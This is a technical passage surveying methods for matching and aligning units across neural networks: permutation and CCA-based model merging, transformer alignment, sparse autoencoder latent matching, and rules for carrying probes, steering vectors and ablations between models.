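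This explanation doesn't cover the ResNets, because their statistics were reset for every method and CCA Merge still beat correlation matching by 12 points on ImageNet.

### The wide ResNet

CCA Merge's small lead on ResNet20 ×8 looks different next to its results on the narrower versions. CCA Merge recovers some of the accuracy that correlation matching loses, and the last column shows how much.

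| Width | Originals | Correlation matching | Weight matching | CCA Merge | Share won back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 69.21% | 28.76% | 21.38% | 31.79% | 7% |
| ×2 | 74.22% | 49.45% | 44.85% | 54.26% | 19% |
| ×4 | 77.28% | 64.65% | 64.66% | 68.75% | 32% |
| ×8 | 78.77% | 72.90% | 74.29% | 75.06% | 37% |

Measured this way, CCA's advantage over correlation matching grows with width. Its lead in points is smallest at ×8 because correlation matching is only six points below the original networks at that width, which leaves little room for improvement. Weight matching does seem to catch up with CCA Merge. CCA Merge recovers 32% of the accuracy that weight matching loses at ×4 but only 17% at ×8, though four merges per method is a small sample for judging a difference of 0.8 points.

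Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks need no permutation before averaging. Averaging VGG-11 networks at 16 times the standard width lowered accuracy by 1.3 points without alignment and by 7.0 points after weight matching. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the width, the drops were 2.7 and 5.1 points. Researchers had usually explained the benefit of width differently, by the larger number of permutations to choose from.

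To see why, write a for a layer's activations and W for the next layer's weights. Averaging both gives

½(Wᴬ + Wᴮ) · ½(aᴬ + aᴮ) = ¼(Wᴬaᴬ + Wᴮaᴮ + Wᴬaᴮ + Wᴮaᴬ)

The last two terms are interference, where one network's weights act on the other's activations. Ito and colleagues found that these terms shrink as networks get wider. A wide network's activations use few of the available directions, and the other network's weights produce little output from them. The networks' active units also overlap less, so applying ReLU to the sum gives nearly the same result as applying it to each part and then adding. The two computations then run side by side, and the merged network behaves like an ensemble. Its activations halve at every layer, but rescaling the final scores corrects for this without changing any predicted class.

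The effect depends on how the networks are trained, since large barriers returned with a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.003. The effect also can't explain much of the result for Horoi and colleagues' ResNet20 ×8 networks, because averaging them without alignment gave only 14% accuracy.

### Permutations that keep the networks apart

If interference is the problem, a permutation can target it directly. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose the P that makes

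‖WᴬPaᴮ‖² + ‖WᴮPᵀaᴬ‖²

as small as possible on average over the inputs. Each term contains products of two entries of P, so this is no longer an ordinary assignment problem and is much harder to solve exactly. Their algorithm starts from a doubly stochastic matrix, solves an ordinary assignment problem to find a promising permutation, moves part of the way towards it and repeats. A second version replaces the activations with weights and needs no data.

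| | VGG-11 ×1, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 ×16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 ×32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 86.72% | 91.88% | 74.49% |
| No alignment | 60.92% | 82.84% | 61.43% |
| Weight matching | 80.42% | 85.32% | 61.38% |
| Low interference, from weights | 87.12% | 89.54% | 70.18% |
| Low interference, from activations | 86.98% | 92.00% | 73.21% |

At standard width, the merged VGG-11 did as well as the original networks. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for CCA Merge, because the training differed enough that averaging without alignment reached 61% here but only 11% in the CCA Merge experiments.

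Given this result, a successful merge isn't enough to show which units of A and B are alike. Weight matching is designed to put B's edge detector in the same position as A's. The low-interference permutation is not, and may well put B's edge detector in a position to which A's next layer gives almost no weight. Both permutations leave B's function unchanged, and the low-interference one often gives a better merged network.

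Leaving the networks unaligned also makes sense when they have learned different things. Ito and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 classes 0–4 and another on classes 5–9, with each output shared by one class from each group. They added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking activations. The merged network reached 83.25% accuracy, compared with 79.51% for the ensemble. In all three of their tests with networks trained on different data, weight matching did worse than no alignment.

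CCA Merge also has trouble when the two networks have little in common. Horoi and colleagues merged two ResNet20 ×8 networks trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-100 classes, and report 46.57% accuracy for CCA Merge and 43.82% for correlation matching. ZipIt!, which can also merge similar units within one network to make room for units from the other, reached 55.08%. When both networks were trained on all the classes, in different proportions, CCA Merge did best, with 66.35% against 62.11% for correlation matching.

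### Merging more than two networks

To merge more than two networks, Horoi and colleagues choose one as the reference, align the others to it and average the weights of all of them. When the group grew from two VGG11 networks to five, CCA Merge's accuracy dropped by less than three points, to around 80%. The accuracy of every other method fell below 20% once the group had more than three networks. With ResNet20, merging 20 networks instead of two lowered accuracy by less than four points for CCA Merge and by about 15 for correlation matching.

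The VGG comparison again lacks the variance correction, and variance collapse gets worse as more networks are averaged. The average of n units with pairwise correlation r keeps a fraction (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. For r = 0.4, that is 70% with two networks and 52% with five. CCA Merge still had a clear advantage in the ResNet comparison, which is fairer.

One reason is that one-to-one matches made through a third network often disagree with direct matches. If unit 3 of B and unit 8 of C both match unit 5 of A, the merge treats them as partners. Horoi and colleagues also matched B and C directly, and on average 50–80% of the units got a different partner from the one they had through A. Crisostomi describes a permutation-based remedy, C²M³, which aligns all the networks to a common parameter space instead of using one as the reference. This guarantees that matching B to C through A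 gives the same partners as matching them directly.

In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) improve one-to-one matching for pairs of neural radiance fields, networks whose weights store a three-dimensional scene. Ordinary weight matching fixes a permutation for each layer immediately, so an early mistake can spread to other layers. Their method starts with a soft version of each match and gradually sharpens it towards the Hungarian algorithm's solution, which lowered the barriers between separately trained networks.

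### Transformers

CCA Merge applies a general linear map to the units of a ReLU network, but only reordering and rescaling them preserve the network's function. Some parts of a transformer also allow more general maps that preserve its function: rotations of the residual stream and invertible maps inside each attention head.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, permute the MLP units and attention heads and rotate the residual stream, using each kind of map where it is exact. Weight matching finds the permutations with the Hungarian algorithm and the rotation by Procrustes alignment. Learned matching starts from that solution and trains the maps to lower the loss of the merged model. The table gives loss barriers for small six-layer models.

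| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Matching by activations, the method most similar to Li and colleagues', barely helped. Permutations learned by minimizing the merged network's loss did much better, but only rotating the residual stream removed the loss barrier between the vision transformers. Training mainly adjusted this rotation and left the permutations of heads and MLP units essentially unchanged. This fits the theory that a transformer's MLP units should match one to one, while its residual stream should match only as a whole.

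In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extend the approach to much larger models. They keep the permutations from weight matching fixed and learn a rotation and scale for the residual stream, plus invertible maps inside each attention head. They also transform both models instead of one. Transforming one could achieve the same alignment, but transforming both makes a good solution easier to find.

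| Alignment | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching of both models | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.23 means that, at the worst point between the two models, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower. Each map preserves its model's function, so all the improvement comes from better alignment, not from retraining.

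The maps inside the attention heads are as general as CCA's. Without them, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. But allowing more general maps helps only if training can find good ones. For ViT-Base, restricting these maps to rotations gave a barrier of 0.88, lower than the 0.97 from training the entries of an invertible matrix directly.

It is less clear how much pairing single units contributes. Weight matching alone did almost nothing for these larger models. When Li and Shen let the permutations change during training, no pair changed, which could mean that the pairs were right or that training couldn't find better ones. Their main ablations always keep the permutations, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither transformer paper includes CCA Merge in its main comparisons. Those comparisons show that freer maps help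 where they are exact, but not whether the benefit of a general map around the MLP units would outweigh the damage it causes.

Size alone doesn't determine whether two language models will merge. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is nearly the same size as the largest of them. Li and Shen suggest differences in training data, initialisation or optimisation as possible reasons, but have not tested them separately.

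## Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

The units compared so far were the networks' own coordinates. Units can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations using only a few of its many latents at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now label SAE latents instead.

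An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, they compute

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where z holds the latents, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and σ sets most latents to zero. Each row of W is one latent's encoder direction, which determines when the latent is active. Each column of D is its decoder direction, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse, either through a penalty on the sum of the latents or by keeping only the k largest, as in a TopK SAE.

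### Why sparsity fixes the axes

If an SAE were trained only on reconstruction, its latents could be rotated freely. For any rotation Q, Dz = (DQᵀ)(Qz), so the decoder can undo the rotation and produce the same x̂. Sparsity removes this freedom. Suppose an SAE has two latents with perpendicular decoder directions, and each input activates exactly one of them.

| Latents | First input | Second input | Active latents per input | Sum of absolute values |
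|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1.41 |

Swapping the latents changes neither the number of active latents nor the penalty. Rotating them doubles the number of active latents, raises the penalty by 41% and requires a negative value, which ReLU can't produce. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would have to drop one of the two values, losing half of the squared length. Two SAEs that both find the best solution for the same activations should therefore differ only in the order of their latents, and one-to-one matching can undo that difference.

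The argument works only if the concepts occur separately often enough. Suppose two latents in a TopK SAE are always active together, with activations in ratios between 1:2 and 2:1. If their decoder directions move slightly closer together and the activations adjust to compensate, the reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. The data therefore don't determine the exact directions.

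One-to-one matching also suits how researchers use SAEs, because they label individual latents. Mixing the latents again with CCA would defeat the purpose of training the SAE.

### Matching by activation and by direction

Latents from two SAEs can be matched by activation or by direction. Matching by activation pairs latents by how strongly their responses to the same inputs correlate, as with neurons. Matching by direction compares the SAEs' weights, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and needs no inputs.

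Decoder directions are comparable only if both SAEs describe the same activation space. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates and Gemma-2-9B's has 3,584, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even if two models have the same width, one's residual stream could be a rotated copy of the other's. An SAE rotated in the same way would then have latents with identical activations but different decoder directions.

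Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a statistical model that separates what networks share from what they don't:

f(x) = A(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + η

Here z(x) is a list of zeros and ones showing which attributes the input has, m(x) holds their strengths, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, A is a dictionary with one direction per attribute, and η is noise. Only z depends on the input alone. Each network has its own dictionary, so if this model is right, feature activations can match across networks even when the directions differ. In support of this, Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features extracted from different networks were typically more alike than the dense activations they came from.

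*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched SAE latents between the two Gemma models by activation, using the greedy one-to-one rule instead of the Hungarian algorithm. Between middle layers, the matched latents had an average correlation of about 0.60. The highest average for any pair of layers was 0.70, and removing latents for things like punctuation raised it to 0.74.

They then used SVCCA to compare the weights of the matched latents, with each matched pair as a row and each model's own coordinates as columns. This tests whether a linear map can carry the directions of one model's latents to those of their partners in the other model. The score reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, while random pairings scored below 0.04. The matching used activations and the score used weights, so the high score isn't just a product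 of the matching criterion. Latents that respond alike also have a similar geometric arrangement in the two models. But the models belong to the same family, so the result may not extend to models from different developers.

### Different directions in a shared space

CLIP is a rare case where both kinds of matching can be tested at once. It is a vision-language model trained to place photographs and their captions close together in one space, so directions for images and text are directly comparable. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings. They then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the decoder directions in each pair of latents with an activation correlation of at least 0.6.

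| SAEs compared | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Two image SAEs with different seeds | 0.168 |
| Two text SAEs with different seeds | 0.170 |
| An image SAE and a text SAE | 0.560 |

Latents that respond to the same image–caption pairs therefore often point in quite different directions. Unreliable latents explain part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both latents were among the 10% most stable across seeds, the distance between image and text fell to 0.34, and for the top 5% it fell to 0.27. Even 0.27 is larger than the distance between seeds, although the seed comparison included less stable latents.

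The difference in directions also explains why a single SAE trained on both image and text embeddings has trouble. Let ρ be the cosine between the image direction and the text direction for the same concept. A single latent for both does best with a direction halfway between them. The squared cosine between this direction and either original is (1 + ρ)/2, so the latent loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length. At a cosine distance of 0.56, ρ is 0.44 and the loss is 28%. The SAE can avoid this loss by using separate latents for images and text, but then no single latent represents the concept in both. Training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterwards preserves both directions.

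Lee and colleagues checked the matches against 65 object categories that people had annotated in photographs. For each category, they independently picked the image latent and the text latent that best distinguished it. Hungarian matching paired the two chosen latents in 29 of the 65 categories, compared with 16 for a single SAE trained on both kinds of embedding. With thousands of possible partners, 29 is far above chance. But in more than half of the categories, a researcher who relied on the matching to find the text latent would get a different latent from the one chosen using the annotations.

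### Alignment methods compared on CLIP

Lee and colleagues also compared one-to-one matching with CCA. They kept the image and text SAEs fixed, fitted each alignment on image–caption pairs from one dataset, and tested retrieval on another. For each image, they ranked all the captions by how similar their latents were to the image's, and they ranked images for each caption in the same way. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which a correct match ranks first.

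They included Sinkhorn matching, which resembles soft matching but has an extra setting, ε. A larger ε spreads each latent's weight over more partners.

| Alignment | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 0.01 | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 0.05 | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| CCA, 256 dimensions | 18.0% | 11.6% |
| CCA, 1,024 dimensions | 20.9% | 12.3% |
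| Procrustes | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate experiment with three runs, Hungarian matching averaged 16.0% from image to text, 2.7 points below its result here. The differences between Hungarian matching, CCA and the better Sinkhorn setting are about that size or smaller, which is too small to rank the three. Procrustes alignment's lead is probably real, because it beat Hungarian matching by 6.8 points in one direction and 6.1 in the other, and it also came first when the correct match only had to be among the top five or ten.

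The most likely explanation for the rotation's better retrieval is that many latents have several partial partners, and a rotation can use all of them. Overfitting can't explain it, because the test used a different dataset. A rotation can always fit the correlations at least as well as a permutation, but that doesn't guarantee better retrieval, because neither method optimises retrieval.

CCA can also mix latents, but it did much worse than Procrustes. One possible reason is whitening, which weights all directions equally and so changes which captions look most similar. Another is that keeping only 256 or 1,024 dimensions discards information. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

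Retrieval recall doesn't measure whether a method identifies which latent corresponds to which. Hungarian matching produced a pairing that a person can inspect, but its recall was about seven points lower than that of Procrustes. Without alignment, the separately trained SAEs had a recall of 0.0% in the three-run experiment, so reordering alone achieved most of the recall that Procrustes did.

Both sets of embeddings come from one model trained to match images with their captions. This makes them easier to compare than embeddings from two separately trained networks, for which the gap between methods could be larger or smaller.

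### Sparse CCA on health models

Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, compared three separately trained models of data from wearable devices. Two were trained on data from an optical pulse sensor and one on data from an accelerometer, which records movement. The data for all three came from the same group of about 172,000 people. Each model represents a minute of data as a vector of 256 numbers, and the researchers averaged these vectors to get one per person.

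They extracted features with three older methods instead of SAEs: principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds each vector only by adding parts. They then aligned the features across models with Hungarian matching on absolute correlations and with CCA.

How well features matched one-to-one depended heavily on the extraction method. In the hardest comparison, between a pulse model and the movement model, ICA gave the few strongest pairs, but correlations dropped quickly after those. NMF's best pairs were weaker, but many more of its features had a reasonably good match. The area under the curve of ranked correlations, which is roughly the average over all pairs, was 0.39 for NMF, 0.32 for the raw coordinates and 0.21 for ICA. The choice of features can therefore nearly double the apparent agreement between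 the same two models.

With CCA, the differences nearly vanished, and the top correlations were about 0.99 for every type of feature. This was inevitable for PCA and ICA because both kept all 256 components. Each is therefore an invertible linear map of the raw coordinates, and such maps don't change the correlations CCA finds. NMF is the only real test, because its non-negativity constraint makes the extraction nonlinear.

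NMF passed that test for correlations but not for classifier transfer. Katuwal and colleagues trained a classifier for heart conditions on one model's features and applied it to another's through CCA. It scored 0.69 with ICA, 0.68 with PCA and 0.59 with NMF, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SAE latents are also a nonlinear function of the activations, and they usually far outnumber the activation coordinates. CCA on SAE latents therefore need not agree with CCA on the original activations or on another SAE's latents.

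The study also used sparse CCA, which penalises the weights, to test whether CCA's mixtures could be made simpler. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sparse CCA kept more than 95% of ordinary CCA's alignment with λ up to 0.02, but the alignment got substantially worse above 0.04. So a good part of the weight in the ordinary canonical directions was unnecessary.

This makes sparse CCA a plausible compromise between the two methods. However, the effect of λ depends on how the features are scaled, so 0.02 isn't a recommendation for other data. The directions can also still mix several features. If a direction combines five, a researcher can read their labels and look for a common theme, but there may not be one.

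### Reproducibility across training runs

Before looking for a latent's counterpart in another network, it makes sense to check whether a second SAE trained on the same network learns the same latent. If it doesn't, a failed match between networks may be due to the SAEs rather than the networks.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens' worth of activations from a language model and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Each pair of SAEs shares the same activation space, so it is valid to match their features by direction.

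They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent passes the weaker test if both matchings give it the same partner in the reference. It passes the strict test if both cosines with that partner are also above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner from encoder and decoder | Passes the strict test |
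|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

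With 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had an agreed partner, but only one in 45 was a close copy of its partner. The average decoder cosine between partners was 0.454, so they typically pointed in noticeably different directions. This is still well above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

A latent's label may not fit the latent it is matched with. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, but an automatic labelling method described one latent as responding to medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner as responding to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In another example, with an average above 0.8, both descriptions were about comparative words, often followed by "than". Automatic labels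 are sometimes wrong, and a few examples can't show how often matched latents get such different descriptions, but these examples suggest checking the cosine as well as the agreement before reusing a label.

Reconstruction quality does not reveal the problem. With 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs usually reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did, even though most of their BatchTopK latents failed the strict test.

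Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two SAEs' latents converge, up to reordering, as the data grow without limit. The proof assumes that both SAEs have the same training objective, that the data represent that objective ever more accurately, that training finds the best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. More data helps with the second condition but not with the last, which is an identifiability condition like those for other models.

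The table doesn't show how close the SAEs are to the highest agreement possible. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position number (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights, which would make the latents easier to reproduce. On the other hand, two reference SAEs with different seeds might pass the strict test for only some of their latents, in which case 29% would be less of a shortfall than it appears.

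Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features, while Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across language models (both cited by Ghosh and colleagues). In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. They reported that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds.

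We would expect this if sparsity fixes the directions of some latents but leaves groups of others free to mix, such as two latents that are always active together. The individual latents in such a group are not stable across seeds, so matching them one to one is arbitrary. Aligning the whole subspace with CCA or Procrustes loses only details that would differ between seeds anyway.

The small distances between seeds in CLIP don't contradict this, because Lee and colleagues calculated them only for pairs of latents whose activations already correlated at 0.6 or more. Latents with a good partner point in nearly the same direction as that partner, but the distances don't measure how many latents have one.

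### Feature splitting

One-to-one matching assumes that each latent has one counterpart. Feature splitting violates this assumption even when both SAEs are good. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and a narrow SAE might have a single latent for dogs while a wider one has separate latents for poodles, terriers and other breeds. Both descriptions are correct, but no permutation of the latents turns one into the other.

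Splitting lowers correlations in a predictable way. Suppose a latent is on for a share p of the inputs and off for the rest. A second SAE splits it into k latents, each on for an equal and separate part of the same inputs. The correlation between the original latent and any one part is

r = √[(1 − p)/(k − p)]

When a latent for a rare concept is split into k equal parts, its correlation with each part is close to 1/√k. This is about 0.71 for two parts, 0.5 for four, and 0.32 for ten. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore discard any rare latent split into more than four equal parts, even though the sum of the parts reproduces it perfectly.

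Splitting could also explain some of the failures in the test on annotated categories. If the image SAE has two elephant latents and the text SAE has one, the matching may pair the text latent with one of the two while the other fits the annotations better.

A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs that a more specific latent already covers. For example, a dog latent might respond to every breed except poodles because a poodle latent already covers them. If poodles make up a fifth of dogs and dogs are rare, its correlation with a complete dog latent is about √0.8, or 0.89. Most researchers would accept that match, but the label "dogs" is wrong for the incomplete latent. If someone switched it off to stop a model from recognising dogs, the model could still recognise poodles.

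Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens.

Letting several latents share a partner is the natural way to look for splitting, as with the neurons that split a dog feature. When Son and colleagues tried this with the two Gemma models, the best SVCCA score fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.69. Sharing can only raise a latent's correlation with its partner, so the drop must come from how the directions are arranged. If several latents in one model are parts of a single latent in the other, their directions should be close to one another. If they share a partner only because they lack a better one, their directions could be anything. The lower score suggests that at least some of the latents shared a partner for this second reason.

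Sparse regression or sparse CCA can search for groups of latents that are candidate splits of an original latent. To find the real splits, a researcher can check, on inputs not used in the search, whether each group predicts the original latent much better than any single member does.

### Testing matches with circular shifts

When the inputs are moments from a film, shuffling them underestimates chance agreement. Neighbouring moments are alike, so latents change slowly, and two slowly changing series can correlate by accident much more than two series of independent values. Shuffling removes these slow changes.

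Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, used a test that preserves them. They trained a TopK SAE on a middle layer of each of three models that process video, audio and text together: Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The inputs were episodes of the sitcom *Friends*, which four people had watched in a brain scanner. From each SAE, the researchers kept between 184 and 190 latents whose activity followed the brain responses, then compared the models two at a time over 13,383 time steps of about 1.5 seconds each.

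For each pair of models, the test has four steps:

1. Match the selected latents with the Hungarian algorithm, using absolute correlations, and record the average correlation of the pairs.
2. Move all of one model's series forward by the same number of time steps, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. The latents keep their slow changes and their correlations with others in the same model, but they no longer line up with the other model's latents.
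3. Find the best matching again for the shifted data and record its average.
4. Repeat this for every shift except those that leave the two series within about 17 minutes of their original alignment, which gives 12,044 shifts.

As with ordinary shuffling, every shift needs its own matching.

| Models | Average matched correlation | Highest average over all shifts | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
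| Qwen3-Omni and Ming | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o | 0.534 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Ming and MiniCPM-o | 0.507 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

No shift scored close to the real alignment, so the p-value is 1/12,045, the smallest this test can give. Neighbouring shifts produce similar results, so the test contains far fewer than 12,045 independent comparisons. But the real score is more than 13 times the highest shifted score, so this hardly affects the conclusion that the matched latents respond to the same moments.

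It is less clear whether the result applies to SAE latents in general, because Zhang and colleagues selected the latents in every model for following the same brain responses. This selection creates some correlation by itself. If two latents each have a correlation of 0.3 with the same brain response and are otherwise unrelated, they have a correlation of 0.09 with each other. To reach 0.5 this way, each would need a correlation of about 0.7 with the brain response, which is a lot to expect from a single latent. So the models probably do share these latents, but the selection may favour broad signals, such as whether anyone is speaking, that almost any model of video and sound would pick up.

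The last column was meant to address this. It gives the average score for 30 random sets of other latents, each as large as the selected set, and these hardly matched. But each set contains only 1–2% of its SAE's latents, so even if every latent had a perfect counterpart in the other model, the other model's random set would include that counterpart only about 1–2% of the time. The scores would therefore be low whether or not ordinary latents are shared. A fairer comparison would match the random latents against the other model's entire SAE, using the same circular shifts to set the chance level.

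## Carrying a label, a probe or an intervention between models

An alignment saves work if it lets a researcher use what she knows about model A on model B. She may know four kinds of thing about A:

- the label of a unit, which describes the inputs that activate it
- a linear probe, a list of weights w whose score w·a, computed from the activations a, tracks some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical
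- a steering vector, a list of numbers v that changes the output in a chosen way when someone adds it to the activations
- the ablation of a unit, which means switching it off to see what changes

Under a general linear map, probes and steering vectors need different rules, and using the wrong one can give a useless result.

### The rules

Let a and b be the activations of A and B on the same input, and suppose b = Ta for an invertible matrix T. Each rule comes from carrying out the operation in A and translating the result into B's coordinates.

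A **steering vector** v in A becomes Tv in B, because adding v to a gives a + v, which T maps to T(a + v) = b + Tv.

**Probe.** Since a = T⁻¹b, the score is wᵀa = wᵀT⁻¹b = (T⁻ᵀw)ᵀb, where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of T⁻¹. So w becomes T⁻ᵀw.

**Ablation.** Let eⱼ be the list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a by I − eⱼeⱼᵀ sets unit j to zero. To do the same in B, go back to A's coordinates, ablate and return:

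b → T(I − eⱼeⱼᵀ)T⁻¹b = b − (T⁻ᵀeⱼ · b) Teⱼ

The right-hand side combines the other two rules, using a probe to estimate how active unit j would be in A and a steering vector to remove that amount.

A label for unit j carries over to the probe T⁻ᵀeⱼ if it describes when the unit is active, and to the steering vector Teⱼ if it describes what the unit does to the output.

Fitted maps usually include an offset, b = Ta + c. It cancels out of the steering rule because a steering vector is a difference between two activations. A probe has to subtract the constant (T⁻ᵀw)·c from its score, which matters if the probe uses a threshold. For ablations, setting the unit to its average instead of zero removes the offset from the formula.

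### A two-unit example

Suppose A has activations (3, 2), and a researcher has a steering vector, a probe and an ablation for unit 1. The table shows what they become under three maps: a swap of the two units, a 45-degree rotation, and a general map with b₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ + a₂.

| | Swap | Rotation | General map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's activations | (2, 3) | (0.71, 3.54) | (8, 5) |
| Steering vector (1, 0) becomes | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 1) |
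| Probe (1, 0) becomes | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, −1) |
| B's activations after the ablation | (2, 0) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (2, 2) |

The probe and the steering vector stay equal to each other under the swap and the rotation, because T⁻ᵀ = T for every permutation, rotation and reflection. Only the swap keeps the ablation on a single unit.

Under the general map, the probe and the steering vector are 72 degrees apart. The probe recovers a₁ correctly, since 8 − 5 = 3. But adding (1, −1) to B's activations would correspond to adding (2, −3) in A, which raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2 by more. Setting B's first unit to zero would be no better, because the resulting (0, 5) corresponds to (−5, 10) in A.

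Matched units in real networks usually differ in scale too. If B's unit is ten times as active as its partner in A, the steering vector has to be ten times as long in B and the probe's weight a tenth as large. Matching by correlation ignores scale, so the researcher has to measure this factor separately.

### When CCA keeps only some directions

CCA gives an invertible map T only if both layers have equal width and the researcher keeps every canonical direction. If she drops the weakly correlated directions, T has no inverse, and some of what she knows about A has no counterpart in the shared space.

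In the earlier two-unit CCA example, the shared coordinate for the sum is (a₁ + a₂)/4 in A and (b₁ + b₂)/5 in B, after subtracting averages. Suppose she keeps only this coordinate, which has a canonical correlation of 1.

- A probe for a₁ becomes 0.4(b₁ + b₂), the best linear estimate of a₁ from the sum. It keeps 80% of the variance, but a probe for a₂ becomes exactly the same thing, so the two units are no longer distinguishable.
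- Adding 1 to a₁ raises the shared coordinate by 1/4. Many changes in B have that effect, including (1.25, 0) and (0.625, 0.625), so she has to choose one. Regressing B's units on the shared coordinate gives (0.625, 0.625), the change that usually accompanies such a rise. The steering vector (1, −1) disappears, because it doesn't change the sum.
- Putting these two together to ablate a₁ removes only half of what the probe reads, since 0.4 × (0.625 + 0.625) = 0.5. Repeating the operation would remove half of the remainder, whereas a second true ablation would have nothing left to remove.

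She can check for the first problem before using B, by measuring how much of a probe's variance in A the kept directions explain.

### Model stitching

The rules assume that T turns A's activations into B's. A small average error doesn't guarantee that T is accurate along the directions B relies on, because those may have little variance. Model stitching tests T by running an input through A up to the aligned layer, applying T, feeding the result into B's later layers and measuring the combined network's performance.

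Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Csiszárik and colleagues used it in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* to stitch image classifiers with the same architecture but different initialisations. They chose the map in two ways. Direct matching fits it to the activations by least squares. Task-loss matching keeps both halves fixed and trains the map to make the stitched network reproduce B's outputs.

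Task-loss matching nearly always worked. Even at the worst layer of a ResNet-20, the stitched network reached 80% of B's accuracy, and at most layers it came close to the original. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several. On later layers, restricting the direct map to rotations and reflections did not hurt performance.

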